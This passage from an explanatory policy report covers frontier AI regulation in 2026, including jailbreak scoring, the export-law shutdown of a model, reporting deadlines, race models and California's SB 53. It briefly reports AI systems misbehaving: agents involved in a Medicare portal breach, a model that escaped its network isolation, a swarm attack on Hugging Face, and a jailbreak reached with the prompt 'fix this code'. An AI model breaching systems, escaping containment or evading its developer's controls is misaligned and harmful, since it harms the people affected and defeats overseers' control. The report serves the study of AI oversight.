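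The industry has since tried to agree on a scale for rating jailbreaks. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, published a draft that scores a cyber jailbreak from zero to three on each of four criteria: how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the first score limits how high or low the overall rating can go.

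Amazon's technique would score high for ease, since the prompt was just "fix this code", according to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*. On Anthropic's evidence, it would score zero for added capability, so the overall rating would be low. If the administration was right that Amazon had reached part of what made Mythos dangerous, the added capability might score two or three. The two sides would still have disagreed, but they would have known to test the added capability by giving the same tasks to weaker models.

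The draft has some problems as a guide for governments. It rates jailbreaks against what attackers can already get, so the same jailbreak will score lower as freely available models improve, even if it does just as much damage. It also classifies jailbreaks without setting a rating at which a government should recall a model. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

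### An export law used to stop a release

No US statute gives a federal agency general power to block the release of an AI model, so the Commerce Department used export law. It cited two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia.

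The law firm Mayer Brown doubts that these powers extend that far. Its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not in itself an export. Congress is considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada has sued, arguing that the department exceeded its authority.

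The usual checks on export licences also didn't apply. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and hadn't needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). He denied that a phone call had caused the order and said the government had evaluated the risks itself. When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, which had found the attack on ChatGPT Agent a year earlier.

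Even an order that a court might overturn can change what companies do. Kessler told Congress that labs now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the process in the president's executive order of 2 June. Under that process, labs may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose the first customers. Participation is voluntary, but a lab that declines now has to consider what happened to Fable 5.

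### The talks over GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was still negotiating, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. OpenAI showed the model to the government and, at the government's request, released it on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. According to Axios, OpenAI called this a short-term step towards wider release and said such reviews were not sustainable.

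The wide release followed in July. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision, while Sam Altman called the talks "a very productive process", according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* instead describes the administration as having delayed and then approved the model. The White House's description is legally accurate, since OpenAI didn't need approval. Transformer's is probably closer to how OpenAI experienced the events, because Fable 5 had just spent 19 days off the market.

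The ambiguity makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. If GPT-5.6 had caused serious harm, the White House could have said it never approved the model, and OpenAI could have said it had done everything the government asked. Neither published what the officials had tested or what would have made them object. However, GPT-5.6 reached the market without a sudden shutdown. Customers and defenders who depend on a model have good reason to prefer a delayed release to a recall.

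### Who in government can judge a model

Transformer reports that the government's own experts had little influence on either decision. CAISI seems to have tested the model itself days before the shutdown, and its head was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities. But Transformer attributes the shutdown to a contest for influence among people close to the president, including advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Kessler's testimony suggests that the government's risk assessment came from CAISI, so either CAISI's findings mattered more than outsiders could see or the order rested on something else. Publishing the assessment would show which, but in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Readers therefore can't check Anthropic's statement that CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

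CAISI also has little money for this job. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, though Axios puts its operating budget at $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year for the work the administration has assigned to it, more than five times the higher figure. A bill in Congress would provide $20 million, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million.

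Money matters mainly for hiring, because anyone who can find a subtle flaw in a frontier model can earn far more at the company that built it. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose experts broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. According to Transformer, the reports OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported flaws that the companies didn't credit, but the difference is unsurprising given the two budgets.

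The White House has since begun to oversee the testers more directly. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October The Information reported a plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House, which a White House official blamed on poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. By 8 November the centre had no permanent leader and staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The change could help avoid a repeat of June, when the decision-makers seem to have paid little attention to the people who had tested the model. But it also gives the testers a reason to avoid findings that their new bosses won't like.

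### The Medicare breach and the reporting clock

A regulator can't contest an incident it hasn't heard about. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents were involved in a breach of a portal for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the government in September. Most reporting laws address only the delay in reporting a breach, not the delay in noticing it.

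*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the deadlines for lab staff. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it didn't apply to the Medicare breach.

| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
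| New York, RAISE Act | A safety incident | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
| | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | |
| | A death | 10 days | |
| | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | |

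To meet a 72-hour deadline, OpenAI would have had to learn of the Medicare breach in the last days of August and tell the government in the first days of September. A 15-day deadline would have left more room. But SB 53 may not have required a report. Its critical safety incidents are injuries or deaths from a loss of control or from stolen model weights, an actual catastrophe, and a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls. If nobody was hurt, the breach would have to fit the last category. The European rule covers serious cybersecurity breaches, so it is easier to apply, although a company could dispute whether it has to tell the EU about an attack on an American system.

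California's deadline also starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a lab that searches its logs thoroughly must report sooner, and has more to report, than one that doesn't look. Labs can't read everything. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and that people read about 50 of them after automated filtering. A law could partly correct the incentive not to look by requiring a lab to report when an incident happened as well as when it noticed, and to explain a long gap.

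The penalties differ even more than the deadlines. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion in Europe and $1 million per violation in California. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. California can fine a company that breaks its own safety framework, but SB 53 doesn't let the state stop a release. The European powers are only a few months old, so their effect on labs still depends mostly on what executives expect the Commission to do.

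### Models that never go on sale

A model's release is an obvious time for a government to intervene. A model that a lab uses only internally may never reach that point, though it often has fewer safeguards and more access to the company's systems. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compare how four sets of rules treat such models and find three kinds of gap.

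Some laws are unclear about when they apply to AI systems that companies use internally. The EU's AI Act seems to cover a system that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts one developed and used solely for scientific research. A lab could argue that this exemption covers a model that designs experiments for the next model. California's and New York's laws explicitly cover internal use, but don't define "extensively", a term that helps determine when the duties begin. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, could require companies to hand over code and model weights, but Kwon and Casper find that its enforcement applies only when a company releases a system externally.

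Assessments can also go out of date. A lab has some reason to keep a model stable for the customers who buy it, but internally it can retrain the model every week and connect it to new tools. California requires a summary of the risks of internal use every three months. If a lab sends one on 1 April and lets its agents start training runs on 2 April, the state may not hear about the change until July, unless another duty applies.

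Regulators know mostly what the lab tells them. California receives a summary of the lab's risk assessment but not the test results behind it, and cannot independently verify the summary. In Europe, a lab has to write a detailed report on a model it puts on the market, but for a model it uses only internally, the main document is the lab's general safety framework. Customers and outside researchers can find a problem in a model on sale, as Amazon did with Fable 5, but not in a model they can't use.

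Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research want CAISSI to set a common standard for reporting how much research and decision-making labs hand over to AI agents. Labs now choose when and how to publish these figures. A common standard would let officials compare labs, but to check the numbers they would need something like the surprise visits to Gujarat's factories.

### Evidence from workplace inspections

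Nobody has run an experiment on whether government pressure makes AI labs safer. The closest evidence comes from workplaces in California, where the state chose some companies for safety inspections at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 workplaces in high-hazard industries that were inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but weren't chosen.

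Injuries fell by 9.4% at inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or the companies' chances of survival. They measured injuries using workers' compensation claims because inspectors also tell companies to keep better injury logs, which can make a workplace look more dangerous just as it is becoming safer. Employers could still have discouraged claims after an inspection, but that should mainly affect minor injuries, and they found a decline in serious ones too.

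Later studies support the basic result but disagree about how long it lasts. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Ling Li and Perry Singleton, 2019) compared American workplaces just above and just below the injury rate that triggered a federal inspection. Inspections reduced injuries serious enough to keep people from their normal work, but only in the following year, and had no detectable effect on other injuries. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied randomly assigned federal inspections. Each inspection prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. The researchers estimated that inspectors could have prevented more than twice as many by choosing workplaces where an inspection was likely to help most.

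Publicity may extend the effect to companies that nobody inspects. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Johnson found that a press release about one workplace's violations improved compliance at others nearby as much as 210 inspections would have. The US government published nothing comparable about Fable 5. Other labs learned that the government could shut down a model, but not which safeguard it had found inadequate, so they knew less about what to fix in their own models.

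These results are encouraging for routine inspection of AI labs, but less so for orders like the one in June. The California inspectors arrived without a particular accusation, applied written rules and usually knew how to fix what they found. A saw guard works much the same way in every workshop, but labs still disagree about what would stop an agent from escaping. The 9% drop in injuries is also an average over many common accidents, so it gives little idea of how much inspections would reduce the chance of a rare catastrophe. Inspectors could still plausibly find ordinary lapses that would make one more likely, such as switched-off monitors or exposed credentials.

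### Decisions made just before a deadline

Regulators can't always take more time, and a deadline can change what they decide. Since the 1990s, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return aims to review most applications by a fixed date. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals clustered in the two months before the deadline, and compared those drugs with drugs approved at other times.

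Drugs that the FDA approved just before its deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with other drugs. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.3 to 27.8, because few drugs are ever withdrawn. If 2% of the other drugs were withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10% of the drugs approved just before the deadline were withdrawn, with an interval from under 3% to 36%. Drugs approved just before the deadline were also more likely to later receive the FDA's most serious warning, with an odds ratio of 4.4.

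FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that their own analysis showed no significant difference. Carpenter and colleagues corrected their data and stood by their conclusion. The study also can't rule out another explanation, because drugs weren't assigned to approval dates at random. A drug with worrying trial results takes longer to review, so it is more likely to be approved near the deadline. It is also more likely to cause safety problems later, even if nobody rushed the review.

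*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a 2012 paper by Carpenter and three other colleagues, covered more kinds of safety problems and again found more problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines may interfere with deliberation late in a review, when reviewers would otherwise be discussing their remaining doubts. A deadline could plausibly suppress useful disagreement in this way, although this evidence is less direct than the count of withdrawals.

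Faster reviews can still do more good than harm. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008) that earlier access to drugs under the fee system had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper estimate of the years lost to drugs later withdrawn was 56,000. A slower FDA would have approved fewer drugs that later had to be withdrawn, but more patients would have waited for drugs that worked.

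The June executive order gives US testers up to 30 days with a model, but the lab doesn't need their permission and can release it on day 31 even if they still have doubts. An FDA reviewer is in a stronger position, because a drug stays off the market if the FDA misses its target date. The Fable 5 ultimatum put the time pressure on the company instead, which had to withdraw its product if it couldn't answer within 90 minutes. Under both arrangements, a deadline can decide the outcome before either side has finished investigating the facts. Officials could instead suspend or delay a model for a few days at a time, and be required to give a new reason for each extension.

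### What the 737 MAX regulator left to Boeing

A government with few experts can ask the company's experts to do the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long authorised some employees of aircraft manufacturers to check designs on its behalf. Boeing's employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

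In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing first designed MCAS to move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, and only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It later raised this to 2.5 degrees and let the software act at low speed. The FAA group that decided what pilots needed to learn didn't know about the low-speed change, and it agreed to leave MCAS out of the manuals. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived that group.

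The House transportation committee's 2020 report on the MAX describes a 2016 internal Boeing survey of employees who worked for the company on the FAA's behalf, in which 39% of respondents had experienced undue pressure. The report also describes cases where FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers. People at both Boeing and the FAA had therefore raised some of the objections, but they lacked the authority to insist on them.

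The FAA had a chance to correct the mistake after the first crash. Its analysts estimated that without a fix, MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency told airlines to remind pilots how to respond and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second plane crashed less than five months after the first. China grounded the MAX the next day and the EU a day later, but the FAA waited until 13 March, citing new evidence linking the two crashes. It kept the plane grounded for 20 months.

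The FAA itself decided to keep the MAX flying, so delegation wasn't the only cause. Delegation also has advantages. Boeing's engineers understood the plane better than anyone at the FAA, and American airlines had an excellent safety record during years when the agency relied heavily on manufacturers. A 2020 law kept the system but required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and made it illegal for managers to interfere with those employees.

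AI regulators already depend on labs for most of what they know, and a government centre with $10 million or $15 million a year will have trouble changing that. Anthropic has offered to provide computing power and have its technical staff work alongside government testers, which would help the testers understand the model quickly. But if the same staff also choose the tests and explain away odd results, the government's findings will mostly repeat Anthropic's judgement. The testers should keep some tests the lab hasn't seen, and the lab should have to tell them whenever it changes a model or its safeguards after testing.

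## Disputes over the pace of development and the content of the rules

On 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each published a statement calling for limits on how AI advances, while both companies went on building more capable models. The statements may well be sincere. A lab that slows down alone makes the whole sacrifice and can't stop its rivals from creating the same danger, so it may keep racing even if it would prefer a general slowdown. Governments could change this by binding every lab at once, but the labs would then have to agree on what the rules should contain, or at least be overruled.

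### A model of the race

The unilateralist's curse can lead someone to release a dangerous model even if all the labs want what is best for everyone. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that also want to be the first to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so any increase in safety makes a team less likely to win. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster. If the winner chose 0.8, there is a 20% chance of a disaster, which is equally bad for everyone.

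The teams also care who wins. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 they don't mind losing, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone's capability is public and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing less than s − Δ. That would give it a payoff of almost s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win. The runner-up therefore accepts defeat only if (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which rearranges to:

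s ≤ Δ / e

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the leader can keep its safety level at 0.8 and still win. If its lead shrinks to 0.1, it has to lower its safety level to 0.2 to win, and the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 80%. The leader takes this risk even if it fully understands the danger, because a more careful choice would let the runner-up win with even less safety.

More rivals make a narrow lead more likely. Information can also make the race more dangerous, since a team that knows its rival is close knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ / (n × e) or 1, whichever is lower. A higher μ means that skill matters more compared with cutting corners. The table applies the two formulas with e = 1.

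| Importance of skill (μ) | Teams | Chance of disaster if capabilities are unknown | Chance of disaster if capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 45% |

In the model, halving the enmity between teams reduces the chance of disaster from 45% to 27% when there are five teams, capabilities are public and μ = 4. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a promise by AI companies to share extraordinary profits. If the losers got part of the winnings, companies would have less reason to cut safety to avoid losing.

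The percentages aren't forecasts for real labs. In the model, teams choose once and can't react to each other, and safety only slows them down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disputes the last assumption. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then nearly always became more interested in the practice. If he is right, safety can help a lab compete, at least for staff. But he concedes that this "race to the top" works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

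### When rivals can respond to each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time. A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, advances at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm is past the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently.

Let a be the rate at which profits grow if both firms race, and g the speed of safety progress as a share of the maximum speed of development. Starting level with the threshold, two firms that always race earn less than two that keep pace with safety if the yearly risk of disaster is above roughly:

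(1 − g) × a

If profits would grow by 20% a year and safety advances at half speed, pacing is better for both firms once the average risk exceeds about 10% a year. (The average accounts for how the risk rises as the firms get further ahead of safety.) But a firm that races alone takes business from its rival, so the firms may keep racing even when both would gain from slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh find a range of risks in which racing and pacing are both stable. In that range, each firm races if it expects the other to race. Above that range, racing is no longer stable.

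The same pattern appears in a simpler game from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Two players who always choose the safe option earn 59 points each. A player who always chooses the unsafe option against a safe opponent earns 121.6 points if there is no disaster. Mutual safety is therefore stable only if the chance of disaster is at least 1 − 59/121.6, or about 51.5%. Mutual unsafe play is stable until the chance reaches about 92%. Two players could agree that the chance of disaster is 70% and still both choose the unsafe option, because each would get even less by being the only one to choose safety.

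These thresholds reflect only the players' own losses. A disaster that killed many people would harm society far more than it would harm the labs' shareholders, so labs could find racing profitable at risks that the public would not accept. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they took some of these social losses into account.

The newer model also leads to a different conclusion about information than the 2013 model. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so cheating on a slowdown becomes more attractive. In the 2013 model, teams can't respond to each other, and knowing that the race is close only helps them decide when to cut corners. Real labs can respond within months, so the newer model seems closer to their situation. It gives labs a reason to disclose the capabilities of their internal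 models to each other or to a trusted evaluator, even for models they don't plan to release.

### The dispute over pace in 2026

In its original safety framework, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the leader's choice in the race model, where safety depends on Δ. Anthropic can argue that pausing in a close race would change only which company built the dangerous model. However, the race model predicts the least safety in a close race, so the new policy removed the promise where it might have mattered most.

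That summer OpenAI did pause some of its work, in response to particular dangers in its own systems. In August it began a two-week suspension of the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment, and it held back its largest planned run until August 28. In September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them escaped its network isolation. OpenAI could start and end these pauses without anyone's permission, so they were quick to arrange, but they did not slow its rivals.

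In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) made a broader proposal. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been helping to build its successors since about the summer, and development had accelerated sharply. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which convinced him that a more capable swarm with similar motives could cause a catastrophe. He thought that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

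In 2023, Amodei had considered a pause pointless because models were too weak to show researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps: embedded evaluators at every leading lab, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally treats an agreement between rivals to produce less as a cartel, even if they say their purpose is safety.

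Fudenberg and Koh write that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back international work on the tools that a slowdown would require. The signatories therefore didn't assume that anyone could already verify a slowdown.

Others questioned whether a slowdown was needed. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg had implied it wasn't, and had cited Meta's decision to delay its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. A lab can delay a model without an agreement, but one company's delay doesn't show that its rivals would do the same when they had more to lose. Jensen Huang called present fears a distraction. According to the Associated Press, President Trump vowed at the end of September never to "stifle" AI. Their opposition mattered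 because the second step of Amodei's plan needed the government's help.

### The statements of 30 November

News reports described Anthropic's new measures as a six-week training delay and a 14-day wait before internal use. The six-week figure is accurate, but the delay could be longer. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, and Amodei said it would wait longer if safety progress was unsatisfactory by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He said no incident or specific concern had prompted the delay.

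Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). The wait doesn't cover every internal use. Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait for a much more capable model, initially 60 to 90 days, with an exception for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa*. An agency could extend that period.

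Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. According to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*, the company had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, so any pause can only apply to later models.

Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it. But METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, the remaining 46 weeks of the year would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed. The delay won't stop all progress, because the company can keep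 training and improving its existing models.

How Anthropic uses the delay may therefore matter more than its length. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that the company had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 internal security issues and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. These changes could make the next model safer even if competitors don't slow down.

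OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposes two principles: there should be changing limits on how much smarter than people an AI may become, and a lab should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on monitorability. The company says its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs have comparable standards.

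OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better predictor would have a lower perplexity. Labs would need to use the same text and a common unit to compare their results. Even then, two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how well they hack, because later training and access to tools also affect their abilities. A threshold based mainly on perplexity might therefore miss the improvements that worry people most.

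Both companies now accept that a lab should sometimes have to prove its safeguards before continuing. They differ more on what to limit and who should have authority. Amodei wants a government agency to set thresholds and to be able to block training, internal use or release. OpenAI calls for shared standards but doesn't specify who would enforce them. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls his proposal "a high-level idea" and says its details will matter a lot.

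Neither company wants to stop. Amodei writes that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Replying in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would, he and the people who want to stop disagree mainly about whether others can be persuaded or compelled to join. If he wouldn't, they disagree about whether anyone can build powerful AI safely, or whether the benefits are worth the risk.

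### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The dispute in California over which safety duties to impose on labs had already lasted two years. In February 2024 Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate such risks. Anthropic asked for changes, and after Wiener accepted some of them, it wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, including some whose employers wanted a veto, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill.

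Legislators had already removed criminal penalties for false statements and a proposed state agency for frontier models from the bill, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Newsom vetoed the amended bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller specialised models could be just as dangerous.

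Newsom then asked a group led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency, whistleblower protections, outside evaluation and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener used much of this in a new bill, SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

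| | SB 1047, as the legislature passed it | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Forbidden if a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Shutdown | Developers had to be able to shut a model down completely | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required, but developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Safety plan | Publish a redacted version and follow it | Large developers must publish a framework and follow it |
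| Internal use | Covered by the duty of care | Large developers must also send the state summaries of their risk assessments |
| Maximum fine | For serious violations, 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, or 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation |

Because of the conflict, SB 53 left out the parts of SB 1047 that could have stopped a release or let an outsider check the lab's account, and it set much smaller penalties for the largest models. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing, a first serious violation could have led to a $100 million fine under SB 1047, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

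In return, California got an expert report, regular information about internal deployment and a law, SB 53, that a leading lab publicly supported. SB 53 applies its main duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which addressed some of the fears about small developers. Newsom's own objection had less effect, as the law still covers models according to the computing used to train them and doesn't cover a small specialised model that might be dangerous.

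The conflict delayed the main duties by a year, from January 2025 to January 2026, and California still doesn't require audits. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complains that politics moves far too slowly for AI, which in four years went from struggling with a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In November 2026 Amodei, himself the head of a lab, called for a federal law with mandatory testing and the power to block dangerous models, similar to the powers that SB 1047's opponents had defeated. This doesn't prove that Newsom was wrong in 2024, when there was less evidence of danger. Nor can anyone know whether an auditor in early 2026 would have noticed the weaknesses that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

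SB 53 also changed what companies write. It requires labs to follow their published frameworks, so a lab risks a fine if it makes an ambitious promise and breaks it. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53 alongside its main safety policy, and worries that companies will give the state one account and use another "for real". There may be ordinary legal reasons to keep the two documents separate, but if a regulator can enforce only the more cautious one, it may have little say over the promises that matter most inside the lab.

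### Opting out of rules

The European Union faced resistance from some labs after it passed the AI Act. The act set duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 showed them one way to meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

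Meta must still comply with the law despite refusing to sign the code, and it has to show its compliance in some other way. Companies can therefore disagree with the code's methods but still have the same basic duties. However, regulators may have to judge different kinds of evidence from different companies, which makes the companies harder to compare. xAI's partial signature at least separated a dispute about copyright and transparency from one about catastrophic risk.

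In the United States, opponents of state regulation have tried to prevent states from making AI rules at all, which is called pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Supporters then tried and failed to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill, as Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported in December 2025. The same month, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal those laws, so SB 53 took effect as planned.

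Companies have a legitimate complaint about complying with fifty different sets of rules, but the 2025 moratorium would have removed state rules without putting federal safety rules in their place. Amodei, quoted by thezvi, wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling". If Congress required risk assessments but not audits, a floor would let California still require audits, while a ceiling would prevent it. thezvi agrees about the most advanced models, but would accept federal law overriding state law on subjects such as deepfakes and content labels, where national uniformity may be worth more.

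The White House accord of September 2026 avoided this dispute by creating no legal duties, so companies that opposed the EU code or a slowdown could sign it. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord has already influenced behaviour, since OpenAI linked its agreements with outside evaluators to it, but nobody can fine a company for leaving.

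Such an agreement addresses only some of the reasons labs race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which applies a race model to the accord, distinguishes three: labs prefer earlier profits, others bear part of the danger, and labs compete to be first. An auditor can check whether a lab follows its own controls, but this does little to reduce the competition unless the lab also expects its rivals to follow theirs. The accord does not require any lab to slow down.

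### How a weak rule can reduce safety

Rules with real penalties can also backfire. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model the relationship between a lab that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist, such as a medical software company, that adapts it for customers. Both can invest in safety and performance, and they share the revenue.

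In their basic example, each unit of safety brings in 1 unit of revenue, which the two companies split equally. Each company pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, a lab that adds x units gains 0.5x − x², which is greatest at x = 0.25. The specialist also adds 0.25 for the same reason, so customers get a product with a safety level of 0.5.

Now suppose the government requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.4, which it already exceeds, and places this duty only on the specialist. The lab can now add no safety and leave all of it to the specialist. The lab's share of the revenue from safety would then be 0.20, more than its profit of 0.1875 before the rule. The specialist still makes money on the product as a whole, so it complies at the lowest permitted level, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

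The table shows the results for this example. It includes only profits from safety, because the rules don't affect the companies' investment in performance here.

| Rule | Safety added by the lab | Final safety | Lab's profit | Specialist's profit |
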